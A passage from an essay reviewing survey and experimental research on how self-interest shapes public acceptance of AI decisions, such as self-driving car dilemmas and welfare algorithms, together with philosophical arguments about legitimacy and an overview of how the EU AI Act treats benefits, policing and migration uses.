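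Willingness to sacrifice one person for many is also weak evidence of impartiality. *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who endorsed such sacrifices in hypothetical dilemmas were no more impartial than others in areas such as giving to charity. Someone who approves of utilitarian cars may just be less reluctant to accept a stranger's death.

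### Does the buying gap hold up?

Later studies mostly show the same mismatch between what people approve of and what they want for themselves. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025), a review, describes an online study by Joo and Kim in which participants rated utilitarian cars as more ethical and better for society but had different preferences as individuals. Mayer and colleagues cite work by Liu and Liu, whose participants were more willing to use a car that protected its passengers and would pay a larger premium for it.

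The newest test is less supportive. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice?* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,032 Koreans to choose between cars that differed in price, yearly accident risk, who was liable for accidents, whether the algorithm was personalised, and whether the car protected the driver or pedestrians. Whom the car protected had no significant effect on their choices. They preferred cars with a lower accident risk and cars for which the manufacturer or software developer was liable instead of the driver.

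Opposing preferences can average out to zero, and men, city dwellers and people with lower incomes did lean towards cars that protect the driver. Still, the result suggests that the earlier surveys made the dilemma seem more important than it would to someone buying a car, because they asked about little else. Bonnefon and colleagues had warned that their figures reflected opinion at the very start of a public debate and might not last.

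None of these experiments measures G. Nearly all of them compare one way of programming a car with another, so they show how people want an AI to treat them and others, but not whether people would rather have a human decide. The exception is the fifth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which participants thought the sacrifice was about as moral for an algorithm as for a human driver. That survey did not compare participants' own cars with other people's.

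### Choosing without knowing one's position

Another way to test for self-interest is to hide from people which choice would benefit them. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, without knowing what position they will occupy. Rawls expected them to favour the worst-off, since anyone might turn out to be one of them, while the economist John Harsanyi expected them to maximise the average benefit, since that gives each person the highest expected benefit. If people choose differently when they know their position, that knowledge must explain the difference.

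Huang, Greene and Bazerman applied the veil to self-driving cars in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (2019). Participants imagined having a 1-in-10 chance of being the passenger and a 9-in-10 chance of being one of the pedestrians, and said which rule they would want. When they later judged the policy without the veil, they were more likely to favour utilitarian cars than were participants who had not done the exercise.

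The veil stage proves little about principle, because the selfish answer and the impartial answer were the same. *Moral Decision Making*, a review, points out that the instructions told participants to answer "from a purely self-interested perspective", and the utilitarian law gave them a 90% chance of living instead of 10%. The later judgment is more informative, because participants were no longer choosing their own odds of survival. Huang and colleagues found a similar shift when people made a real choice between a more and a less effective charity, and report that neither anchoring on the first answer nor perspective-taking in general could explain it.

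Bruno, Spoto and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, had the same people judge a crash several times while revealing more about it each time. In the first of their two studies, 239 Italians began with no information about themselves or the others, then learned a little, and finally learned whether they were the passenger or a pedestrian. Being personally involved made people less utilitarian. The order in which they received the information also seemed to affect their judgments, so a person's answer behind the veil is not fixed.

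A medical example outside AI shows how large the effect can be. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues asked people during the Covid-19 pandemic whether scarce ventilators should go to younger patients first. Older participants opposed this, but favoured it when asked what they would want if they didn't know whether they were young or old. The pattern held in two samples, of 414 and 1,276 people.

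### Choosing principles for an AI

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) had people choose how an AI should behave from behind a veil of ignorance, then lifted the veil to see whether they stood by their choices. In five experiments, 2,508 people played a game about harvesting trees. Each participant had a field and believed that three other people did too, although the others were computer programs. Some fields had many trees and others few, and participants expected a bonus that grew with their harvest.

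Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when adding to the harvest. It could help the players who were worst off or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. Half of the participants knew their field when they chose, and the rest learned it only afterwards.

In four of the five experiments, people behind the veil were more likely to have the AI help the worst-off. In the largest version of the basic game, with 890 people, the veil multiplied the odds of this choice by 2.6. In a version where participants moved a figure around a virtual field, it multiplied the odds by 2.2.

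The veil had no detectable effect in the remaining experiment, where the options were called "Principle A" and "Principle B" and participants saw only charts of the results. Weidinger and colleagues take this to mean that people need a description in words to start thinking about fairness. Perhaps the word "disadvantaged" also influenced participants' choices in the other experiments.

In an almost pure form of the reversal test, every participant got a new field at random after the round and said which principle they would choose next. Some now had a self-interested reason to switch. For example, a player who chose to help the worst-off when their field was poor might now have a rich field and gain more from the other principle.

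| Kept their original principle although changing would pay (890-person experiment) | Chose behind the veil | Chose knowing their field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had chosen to help the worst-off | 66% | 30% |
| Had chosen to collect the most trees | 29% | 33% |

Among people who knew their field when they first chose, about two thirds abandoned their principle once it stopped helping them, whichever of the two they had chosen. Their choices were therefore mostly self-serving in the sense defined above. Choosing from behind the veil produces lasting commitment only to helping the worst-off. Most people who chose that principle behind the veil kept to it, while those who chose the largest harvest did not.

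The veil may have filtered out selfish choices without making anyone less selfish, which could explain the difference between 66% and 30%. People with poor fields had two reasons to help the worst-off, fairness and profit, and the group that knew its fields will have included many whose reason was profit. Hiding the fields kept such people from knowing which choice would benefit them.

Participants also lost no money by sticking to a principle, because the second round was hypothetical and Weidinger and colleagues paid everyone the full harvesting bonus in the end. It is unclear how many of the 66% would have stuck to theirs if it had cost them real money.

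People might also help the worst-off behind a veil out of caution, since they could be the ones with the poor field. Weidinger and colleagues think fairness matters more. In the first experiment, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just chosen to help the disadvantaged will naturally call it fair.

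In a further experiment, however, participants who knew that the other players were bots were still more likely to help the worst-off if they chose behind the veil, although no other person could benefit. Caution explains this better than fairness does, unless people apply fairness out of habit. These participants were no more likely to stick to their principle if they had chosen behind the veil, but this null result is weak evidence because the experiment had only 253 people.

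The game always had an AI assistant, so it can't show whether people behind the veil would prefer an AI to a human. The nearest evidence is Claudy and colleagues' experiment, where most people chose the AI when they did not know whom the human's bias favoured.

### Working for an AI boss

If people judge AI authority by what it has done for them, someone whom an AI has just treated badly should want less of it everywhere. Margalit and Raviv tested this in an experiment with an AI boss. In February 2023 they surveyed American workers on Mechanical Turk about using algorithms instead of people for public decisions such as parole, food stamps and police patrols. They then offered the workers either a dull task for $1 or a more attractive task, described as suited to people who see the bigger picture, for $3.

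Three days later, the workers were told which task they had been given and whether an algorithm or a member of the hiring team, called Daniel or Danielle, had chosen it. Margalit and Raviv had actually assigned the tasks at random, and the work was identical. Everyone rated the tone of eight expert comments, which were mostly positive about AI, mostly negative about AI, or about fashion. Several days after that, an employer that appeared unrelated asked them about public decisions again.

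The AI boss did not change the workers' views, even when it had refused them the better task. They had noticed the AI boss, since those who had one were less satisfied and put in less effort. Some who lost out complained that "An algorithm doesn't know me personally". Others felt overlooked by a human boss too, complaining that "Danielle has no idea who I am".

Reading the comments changed people's views most clearly on where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Positive comments raised support for AI there by 12 percentage points, and negative ones lowered it by 8. People who were initially sceptical became more favourable after reading positive comments, which one would not expect if they were merely defending a position that suited them. Opinions on parole and restraining orders barely moved.

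This counts against a crude form of self-interest, in which people base their policy views on whether they personally won or lost. The workers in Wang and colleagues' study did think less of an algorithm that had failed them, but they were rating that particular algorithm. Personal outcomes may affect people's opinion of the system that judged them without affecting their opinion of AI in government.

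The stakes were tiny, however, because a worker who missed out lost only $2. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people may not connect their own experience with public policy, or may think about society as a whole when they answer policy questions. They recommend testing experiences closer to government, such as an AI refusing someone a visa or a benefit. Those experiences would be a fairer test of whether self-interest affects people's views.

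### Which explanations fit which findings

| Finding | Best fit | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients resist AI for themselves and for an unusual stranger, but not for an average person (Longoni and colleagues) | Knowledge of one's own situation | People may think themselves unusual because it suits them |
| Support for the AI depends on whom the human favours (Claudy and colleagues) | Self-interest | The question invited strategic answers |
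| Black respondents prefer a Black official to an AI (Gaozhao and Wright) | Group loyalty | They may expect fairer treatment rather than favours |
| Claimants are warier of AI than non-claimants (Dong and colleagues) | Knowledge, stakes or self-interest | Claimants differ in all three at once |
| More people hand a donation decision to an AI than to a person (Hüholt and Szech) | None of the five | The decision never affected the participants |
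| People acting for somebody else delegate less to AI (Freisinger and Schneider) | Not imposing risks | They may fear having to explain themselves |
| People want utilitarian cars for others more than for themselves (Bonnefon and colleagues) | Self-interest | Approving and buying are different acts |
| Most passengers spare a lone pedestrian (Frank and colleagues) | Not imposing risks | They only imagined dying |
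| People drop a principle when it stops paying (Weidinger and colleagues) | Self-interest | The second choice was hypothetical |
| An AI boss does not change views on public decisions (Margalit and Raviv) | Counts against self-interest | The loss was $2 |

Self-interest is clearest in the experiments where people could see exactly who would gain. They mostly wanted a good outcome and accepted whichever decision-maker or program offered it. They would probably have treated two human officials the same way. This makes them self-serving about results, which is different from holding a double standard about AI.

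The gap between claimants and non-claimants is the most important ambiguous finding, because it comes from real differences in people's lives. A claimant knows more about welfare offices, has more to lose from a wrongful refusal and would gain from a lenient judge. Any of these could make her warier of an AI. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking claimants about a stranger in the same circumstances. If they were still wary on the stranger's behalf, their wariness would be principled. Researchers could also tell non-claimants in detail what happens to someone whose benefits stop, to see whether information alone closes the gap.

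The missing test for group loyalty is to show respondents how officials have behaved. A Black respondent who prefers a Black official might change her mind if she learned that white officials in her office approve the same share of Black applicants as Black officials do. If she did, she was looking for fair treatment. If she still preferred the Black official, that would suggest that she is loyal to her group or values seeing her community represented.

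### Self-interest as information about harm

Claimants may be the only people who know how much the AI would hurt them. That is a reason not to dismiss their opinion as biased and rely instead on people with nothing at stake, even if claimants oppose the AI purely because they expect it to hurt them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI saves the welfare office £20 per claim but wrongly refuses 5 more claims in every 100. An official who thinks a wrongful refusal costs a claimant £200 will put the added harm at £10 per claim and approve the system. Claimants know that a missed rent payment brings penalties and perhaps an eviction notice, so the real cost is nearer £1,000. The added harm is then £50 per claim, which is more than the system saves. A self-interested objection can therefore contain the fact that determines whether the system should be approved.

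A veil of ignorance can hide relevant facts as well as biases. Someone who has never claimed benefits can set aside her interests as a taxpayer and still not know what it is like to have her payments stopped. The non-claimants in Dong and colleagues' study had this difficulty and overestimated how readily claimants would accept the AI.

How much we learn from a person's self-interested view depends on what we already know. A passenger who wants a car that protects passengers over pedestrians tells nobody anything new, since pedestrians want to survive just as much. A claimant who explains how a wrongful refusal harmed her may well be telling the official something new, but she also has a reason to exaggerate and may know little about how slow decisions harm other people. The official can check the rent penalties and the eviction notice without judging her motives.

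## What the differences do to arguments for legitimate AI authority

An official who has checked the harm wrongful refusals do may still decide to use the AI, but she will have to answer the people it refuses. One who has lost her rent money may ask what gives the system the right to decide about her. The official could reply that the public accepts AI decisions, that a majority authorised them, that they produce better results than caseworkers do, or that they are impartial. Each reply needs a factual premise and a premise about what gives anyone the right to decide.

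| Argument | Premise about the facts | Premise about the right to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public acceptance | Most people accept AI decisions | Whatever most people accept has the right to decide |
| Majority authorisation | A majority, or its representatives, chose the AI | A majority's choice binds the minority |
| Better results | The AI decides better than officials | Whoever decides better has the right to decide |
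| Impartiality | The AI has no favourites | An impartial decider has the right to decide |

### Being accepted and having the right to decide

An authority has *descriptive legitimacy* if people regard it as rightful, and *normative legitimacy* if it has the right to decide, whatever people think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used the descriptive sense because he wanted to explain obedience. He thought obedience was more stable when people believed in a regime than when they obeyed from habit or self-interest. Surveys about AI measure descriptive legitimacy at best.

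*Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) gives two reasons to reject the simplest argument from acceptance to normative legitimacy, which is that an authority is rightful if people believe it is. First, calling a government legitimate is a statement about the government's rights, but this view turns it into a statement about its subjects' feelings. Second, if feelings were enough, a government could acquire the right to rule by indoctrinating people, and a welfare office could make its AI legitimate with a good advertising campaign.

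Simmons, following John Locke, defends a different link. On this view, political power over a person is legitimate only if she has actually consented to it, freely and knowingly. A government can therefore have the right to rule one subject and not her neighbour. Telling a pollster that AI is acceptable doesn't count as consent, because it doesn't give anyone a right to rule. Applying to an office that uses AI looks more like consent, but a claimant with no other way to pay her rent is hardly free to refuse.

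David Hume objected to Locke that most governments began in violence and never had anyone's consent. The same objection applies to welfare offices, since the claimant probably never consented to the caseworkers' authority. A strict consent theory therefore gives her no reason to prefer them to the AI.

Other philosophers ask what people *could* agree to. For John Rawls, coercive power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Some of his successors require everyone to share the reasons for a decision, while others require only that everyone can support it for reasons of their own. A claimant's dislike of AI doesn't by itself refute either kind of justification, because she might be unreasonable, though a reasonable person might share her grounds. Rawls also meant his principle for constitutional essentials and basic justice, and it is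 debatable whether a benefits office's use of software falls under either.

### Who the public is

Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) provide some of the broadest evidence of public acceptance. For *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, they surveyed about 17,000 people in Canada in 2019 and 15 European countries in spring 2020. Respondents read that an algorithm might, for example, choose whose taxes to audit or which patients a hospital should see first. They then judged eight reasons a government might have for using AI to make decisions, such as saving money or avoiding officials' biases.

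A narrow majority, 55.6%, accepted at least five of the eight reasons. The figure ranged from 44.3% in France to 67.2% in Italy. Opinion was polarised, with 19% accepting every reason and another 19% accepting none. Sidhu and colleagues counted "not sure" as a refusal, so outright opposition was lower than these figures suggest.

People with low incomes accepted about 0.6 fewer reasons than others, and women about 0.3 fewer, after adjusting for age, education and political views. People with low incomes are also more likely to need benefits, so the people a welfare AI would make decisions about are probably less favourable than the 55.6% suggests. The most widely accepted reason was reducing fraud against the government (64%). Everyone benefits from the savings, but the AI's mistakes harm the people it investigates.

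The survey can't show how much acceptance depends on whom a decision affects, because the question didn't specify who would be affected and offered no human alternative. A respondent could also accept a reason for using AI in government and still not want it to decide her own case. In an earlier European survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people chose between two statements about decisions that affect them. 16% preferred to have algorithms judge them, while 64% felt uneasy about computers doing so and preferred humans.

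The size of a minority affects how well an average represents it. In Dong and colleagues' American survey, claimants rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-claimants did, on a 100-point scale where anything above 50 favours the AI. Suppose that claimants are 20% of the population and that non-claimants' average rating is *N*. The population average is then

0.8*N* + 0.2(*N* − 5.9) = *N* − 1.18

The national average lies 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. A national poll would therefore describe non-claimants, whom the AI never decides about, quite well, but its error would be about four times as large for the claimants whom the AI does decide about.

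One remedy is to give claimants more weight because they have more at stake. If each claimant counts *k* times as much as a non-claimant, claimants' share of the total weight is 0.2*k* / (0.2*k* + 0.8).

| Weight of each claimant (*k*) | Claimants' share of the total | Points below non-claimants | Points above claimants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 33% | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 2.95 | 2.95 |
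| 10 | 71% | 4.2 | 1.7 |

Even if only claimants counted, the average would fall by just 4.7 points. Giving claimants extra weight could shift the overall preference from the AI to the public servant only if non-claimants averaged between about 51.2 and 55.9. Above that range, both groups prefer the AI on average, and below it the unweighted average already favours the public servant. In the British study, the average was 45.4 when the AI and the public servant performed equally well, so extra weight for claimants would probably not have changed the result.

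The 5.9-point gap makes the factual premise of the argument from public acceptance somewhat misleading. The larger problem is the argument's other premise, that acceptance confers a right, which would be doubtful even if claimants and taxpayers agreed completely.

### What people accept when they accept a decision

A claimant might trust an AI to decide her claim correctly but resent having no say in how it works. Political scientists therefore distinguish *input legitimacy* (whether citizens can influence a decision), *process legitimacy* (whether the procedure is fair) and *output legitimacy* (whether the results are good).

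Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, measured all three in an online experiment with 572 volunteers from a German-language panel in April 2019. Participants read about how the European Union divides up its annual budget, and all saw the same pie chart of the result. Some read that EU politicians made the decision, some that an AI made it alone, and some that an AI made proposals for politicians to pass. Participants gave ratings on five-point scales. The table shows how the ratings for the two AI versions differed from those for politicians alone.

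| | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input: citizens could take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Process: fair, satisfactory, appropriate | −0.35 | +0.07 |
| Output: would achieve the budget's goals | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Output: acceptance of the decision | −0.35 | +0.03 |

The AI alone scored lower than the politicians on every measure. When the AI only made proposals, the ratings for process and output did not differ significantly from those for politicians. But participants still thought citizens had less influence, even though elected politicians had the final word. They already rated the existing system low on input, at 1.90 out of 5.

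A government that asked only whether people accepted the budget would have found no problem with the AI's proposals and missed the loss of influence. Similarly, if claimants accept an AI's decisions as readily as taxpayers do but feel more strongly that nobody listened to them, a survey with one general question about acceptance will miss that difference.

The experiment can't show whether such a gap exists, because an EU budget affects everybody and Starke and Lünich did not vary who was affected. The participants were also unusually well educated (59.4% had a tertiary education), and they were judging the AI of 2019. The lower rating for achieving goals may have faded as AI has improved, but better AI wouldn't by itself give citizens more influence.

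### When a majority chooses for the people affected

The official's second argument is better than her first because voting for a law has consequences that answering a survey doesn't, and people who lose a vote are usually still bound by the result. The second argument depends on the premise that a majority's choice binds the minority, a premise democrats often defend by pointing out that everyone had an equal say.

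In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that an equal say shows people equal respect only if they have roughly equal stakes. Otherwise it lets people with little to lose overrule people with much to lose. They would distribute power in proportion to stakes, measured by how much a decision affects people's interests rather than by how strongly they feel about it.

Unequal stakes cause trouble only if claimants and taxpayers want different things, and the gap in ratings shows that they partly disagree. Suppose people vote for the AI if they would rate it above 50. If ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 28.7 points, as in the British study, a 5.9-point gap near the middle of the scale means about 8 percentage points less support among claimants. The AI might then get 54% of non-claimants' votes and 46% of claimants'. If claimants were a fifth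 of voters, it would win with 52.4% of the total, although most claimants voted against it. It would lose if each claimant's vote counted more than four times as much as a non-claimant's.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept equal votes in national elections because people's stakes are roughly comparable when a government decides many issues, from schools to defence. Their objection therefore applies more directly to a referendum on the welfare office's AI than to a law passed by an elected parliament. A parliament can also hear from claimants and amend the proposal, though it may not do so if claimants are few.

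They support the proportional rule with a theorem. Let *I*(*x*) be how well option *x* serves a person's interests, and let *f* be a function that gives extra importance to improvements for people who are badly off. In a vote between the AI and caseworkers, each person's vote has the weight

| *f*(*I*(AI)) − *f*(*I*(caseworkers)) |

Each person's vote is weighted by the size of her gain or loss, adjusted for how well off she is. If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, the weighted votes for the AI equal the total adjusted gains and those against it equal the total adjusted losses, so the AI wins exactly when the gains exceed the losses.

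For example, suppose an AI would save each of 80 taxpayers £5 a year and cost each of 20 claimants £30 on average through wrongful refusals. With equal votes, the AI wins by 80 to 20. With votes weighted by how much each person has at stake, it loses by 600 to 400, even if a pound matters equally to everyone. If it cost claimants only £15 each, it would win the weighted vote by 400 to 300, unless a pound mattered at least a third more to a claimant than to a taxpayer.

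### Who should have a say, and how much

The proportional rule extends the *all-affected principle*, which holds that people affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, describe the principle's simplicity as attractive. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, defend weighting votes by stake on the ground that people should be authors of their own lives. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters enormously to a different person and slightly to the other two. Each person could lose by two to one on the proposal that matters most to her if votes are equal, but gets her way on it if votes are weighted by stake.

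Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca have proposed instead that everyone should have the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them. A claimant could then use more of her power on benefits but would have less left for schools. Angell and Huseby reject this because they think a person's say in one decision should not depend on her say in others. Under their own rule, someone affected by many decisions has more power overall.

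In practice, any such rule needs a list of the people affected. A wrongful refusal affects the claimant, her children and the landlord whose rent she can't pay. Next year's claimants have a stake too, and many of them don't yet know they will lose their jobs. If all these people count, the line between claimants and the rest of the public is much less clear than in a survey.

The *all-subjected principle* gives a say to everyone who is subject to the law, which seems to exclude the landlord's interest in the rent. But it may not favour claimants much either, because benefit law covers everybody who might claim, so in one sense the taxpayer is as subject to it as the claimant. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that even the best version of the principle has serious difficulties and might work best as part of the all-affected principle. The choice between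 the principles also matters for foreigners, because a country's immigration AI affects a visa applicant abroad, who has no vote there, as much as a welfare AI affects a claimant.

People may also answer strategically. A claimant who would honestly rate the AI at 40 can lower the average more by answering 0, and extra weight would increase the effect. A vote between two options avoids this problem because, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, voters gain nothing by voting insincerely once the weights are fixed. People could still exaggerate their stakes while the weights are being set, so somebody would have to estimate those stakes from evidence such as rent arrears rather than from what people say.

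Taxpayers' stakes also count, and though each may save only a few pounds, there are many of them. In the example above, if the AI saved each taxpayer £8 instead of £5, their votes would total 640 and outweigh the claimants' 600. Claimants might think it wrong to take £30 from each of them for such a small saving, but a rule that adds up stakes can allow it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also note that voting systems once excluded people without property, partly on the theory that only taxpayers had a stake in politics. Whoever measures the stakes can easily use the same principle against claimants.

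### Better results, but by whose standard?

The philosopher David Estlund set out, in order to reject it, an argument that experts should rule. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, adapts it to *algocracy*, his term for government organised around computer algorithms. The expert version runs as follows:

1. There are standards for judging the results of public decisions that don't depend on how anyone made them.
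2. Some people know better than others how to meet those standards.
3. If so, decisions are more likely to be legitimate when those people make them.

The official's third argument replaces the experts with an AI. The gap can cause problems even in its seemingly harmless first step, because claimants and taxpayers may not agree on what counts as a better result. In Dong and colleagues' conjoint experiment, non-claimants gave speed about twice as much weight as claimants did. If an AI program halved the wait but raised wrongful rejections by a tenth, adding up the separate effects of the two changes suggests that non-claimants would be about 8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and claimants about 1 point less likely. An official who called this program better would be judging it by the taxpayers' standard.

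If the AI is both faster and more accurate, as a good system in 2026 may well be, there is no trade-off between speed and accuracy. The gap then does little to weaken the claim about results, unless the AI is better on average but worse for some group, such as people with unusual cases.

The argument's third step remains open to question however good the AI is. Simmons distinguishes justifying a kind of institution, by showing that it is morally acceptable and worth having, from showing that a particular institution has the right to rule particular people. Better results can justify a kind of institution, but they don't obviously give any particular one that right, just as a stranger who would manage a family's money better than the family does has no right to take it over.

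Joseph Raz gave results more weight. On his view, an authority is normally legitimate over someone if she would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by obeying it than by relying on her own judgment. This fits the caseworker well, because she has reason to pay everyone who is entitled. If she does so more reliably by following the AI, it may have authority over her. But when the AI refuses the claimant money, it doesn't tell her what to do, so Raz's test leaves its authority over her largely unsettled.

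Danaher's own objection is that people must be able to take part in and understand the procedures that govern them, and that algorithms make both harder. He compares government to an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm puts goods wherever there is free space, so workers need the algorithm to find anything. They know that the system saves space, but they can't follow how it works. Danaher thinks this general understanding isn't enough for coercive decisions, and that people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind them, though they needn't understand every detail.

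This requirement concerns the people a decision affects, so satisfying taxpayers doesn't meet it for claimants. Taxpayers may be content to know that the AI finds wrongful claims quickly, but a claimant needs to know whether it counted last month's extra hours as permanent.

Danaher doubts that human review would solve the problem, because reviewers would need experts to explain the system, and power would pass to the experts. He also considers giving everyone a personal AI to explain the government's. This was mostly a proposal when he wrote, but a claimant can now ask a chatbot to explain her refusal letter and draft an appeal. His worries still partly apply, because the chatbot doesn't have the welfare office's data, other people designed it, and she may defer to it instead. But it could still help her raise a specific challenge she would otherwise have missed.

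His objection may also be too broad, since few claimants understand how a human caseworker reaches a decision either. Danaher replies that people already rely too heavily on experts, and that this is no reason to make matters worse. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* criticises him on different grounds, arguing that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. It also doubts that standards developed for human rulers apply to algorithms. A welfare office's human managers still owe claimants an explanation when they use an AI, though the paper's argument might hold for an AI that governed alone.

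### Impartiality and who benefits from bias

The official can use her last argument to turn the gap to her advantage. If people resist the AI because they hope for favours from a human, their resistance is a poor reason to keep the human. Danaher reports that the legal scholar Tal Zarsky suggests something similar: automated decisions may protect minorities from officials' prejudices, and the privileged majority may dislike automation because it prefers a system that puts the burden on others.

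Claudy and colleagues' experiments support part of this. Far fewer people chose the AI when they knew the human was biased in their favour than when they chose behind a kind of veil of ignorance. So a gap that comes from people hoping for favouritism doesn't weaken the argument from impartiality, and may strengthen it.

But the people who resist AI in government are often the less privileged. Claimants are warier than non-claimants, and in the 16-country survey people with low incomes accepted fewer reasons for using AI. Zarsky's suggestion implies the opposite. A Pew survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite shows that which group is more accepting can depend on the decision. African American respondents were more likely than white respondents to think it fair to use algorithms for personal finance scores (45% compared with 25%), but also more likely to think it unfair to use them for scores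 that predict whether someone will commit a crime (61% compared with 49%).

Members of a disadvantaged group may have good reason to doubt the premise that the AI is impartial. Danaher declines to endorse Zarsky's argument partly because prejudice can enter when people turn a problem into steps that a computer can follow. If claimants or minorities are wary because of their experience with such systems, the gap in acceptance is a reason to check the AI's error rates for each group. Wariness that comes only from a general dislike of machines is not evidence against the premise.

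Even true impartiality wouldn't be enough to give an AI the right to decide. Drawing lots among applicants is perfectly impartial, but a welfare office that did so would refuse people who were entitled to money and pay people who weren't. The argument from impartiality therefore also needs a premise about accuracy, and people disagree about which mistakes matter most.

### If legitimacy never depended on opinion

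Some philosophers would say that most of this worry about surveys is misplaced, because if people's attitudes never gave anyone the right to rule, differences between those attitudes can't take it away. Simmons says explicitly that a state can be legitimate but unpopular if its subjects are badly informed or immoral, and that the lack of support is then their failing. If these philosophers are right, the 5.9-point gap matters only as a possible sign that the AI harms claimants or is biased against them.

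On this view, a welfare office that finds a gap should look for wrongful refusals, and it may go ahead with the AI if claimants turn out to be mistaken about it. The office should look just as hard if it finds no gap, since claimants may not know that the AI is treating them badly. Both conclusions seem right, and a theory that relied on approval would have trouble reaching either.

Claimants' views still matter even if legitimacy doesn't rest on opinion. On Simmons's own account, each person's consent is necessary, so a claimant's refusal to consent counts even if she is wrong about the AI's error rate. The political theorist David Beetham takes a position in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which is different from their merely believing that it is legitimate. An official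 would then have to defend the AI by standards that claimants hold, such as avoiding wrongly refusing claims, and couldn't rely on the savings alone.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give another reason to listen to claimants. People have an interest in running their own lives and in having others recognise them as able to do so. Being overruled by people with less at stake damages that interest even if the decision turns out well. If this is right, an AI that never made a mistake could still wrong claimants who had no part in choosing it, as could an equally flawless new team of caseworkers.

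## How laws and public consultations treat the people decided about

A welfare claimant who had no part in choosing the AI may still have some protection from it. A law may limit how the welfare office can use it, or officials may have consulted people like her before installing it. Outsiders could have less of both kinds of protection, because lawmakers answer to voters and officials tend to consult people who are easy to find.

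### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans some uses of AI and classes others as *high-risk*. High-risk uses, listed in the Act's *Annex III*, are legal but must meet extra requirements, such as human oversight.

| Area | High-risk uses include |
| --- | --- |
| Benefits (point 5(a)) | Judging who is eligible; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming benefits |
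| Policing (point 6) | Lie detection, judging evidence, assessing who may offend or become a victim |
| Migration, asylum and borders (point 7) | Lie detection, assessing the risk a traveller poses, helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications |

The law treats claimants, suspects and asylum seekers alike in this respect. A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it only does something minor, such as sorting files, but not if it profiles people. Both rules are in Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online.

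According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, AI that detects people at sea so that a border patrol can intercept them is high-risk under point 7, even on the high seas. Point 7 doesn't cover AI that forecasts migration flows or picks out a whole flight for health tests, because it doesn't assess any identifiable person. The survey respondents who accepted algorithms more readily for judgments about groups made a similar distinction.

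The EU AI Act permits some harsh uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. For example, an AI may use nationality to rank visa applicants by how likely they seem to overstay, unless this amounts to a general scoring of people's behaviour. By contrast, Article 5(1)(d) forbids using a profile alone to predict that someone will commit a crime. That ban protects citizens and foreigners alike, but the overstay predictions that remain legal affect only foreigners.

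As of December 2026, the bans apply but the main requirements for high-risk systems do not. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these requirements for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Article 113). EU lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities (recital 40). Systems already in use by the new date do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (Article 111(2)).

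Article 111 of the EU's AI Act gives AI in the EU's large shared databases until 31 December 2030 to comply, provided it was in place before August 2027. An article on Verfassungsblog, a website about constitutional law, points out how long this delay is for migration databases. But the deadline for a welfare office's old system is only five months earlier, so the delays treat migrants and welfare claimants almost the same.

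### Looser rules for police and border authorities

The difference is clearer in what the public can find out. Under *Article 49* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, public authorities must register their use of high-risk systems in an EU database. Anyone will be able to look up a welfare office's system, but entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see (Article 49(4)). These entries also contain less information, omitting the instructions for use, for example, according to the copy of Annex VIII on Springlex (2024).

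A lawyer could therefore use the database to check whether a welfare office uses AI to assess claims, but not whether an asylum office does. The Omnibus helps a little, because Article 77 now lets public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, but not lawyers or journalists, request documents from the authority supervising the system. The authority must respond without undue delay.

When an AI identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face on camera to a database, *Article 14* of the Act, in the European Commission's edition, requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum (Article 14(5)).

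Under the waiver, somebody must still be able to oversee and overrule the system. The waiver doesn't affect ordinary decisions about benefits, because the two-person rule never covered them. But it removes a check in the places where a false match is most likely to lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

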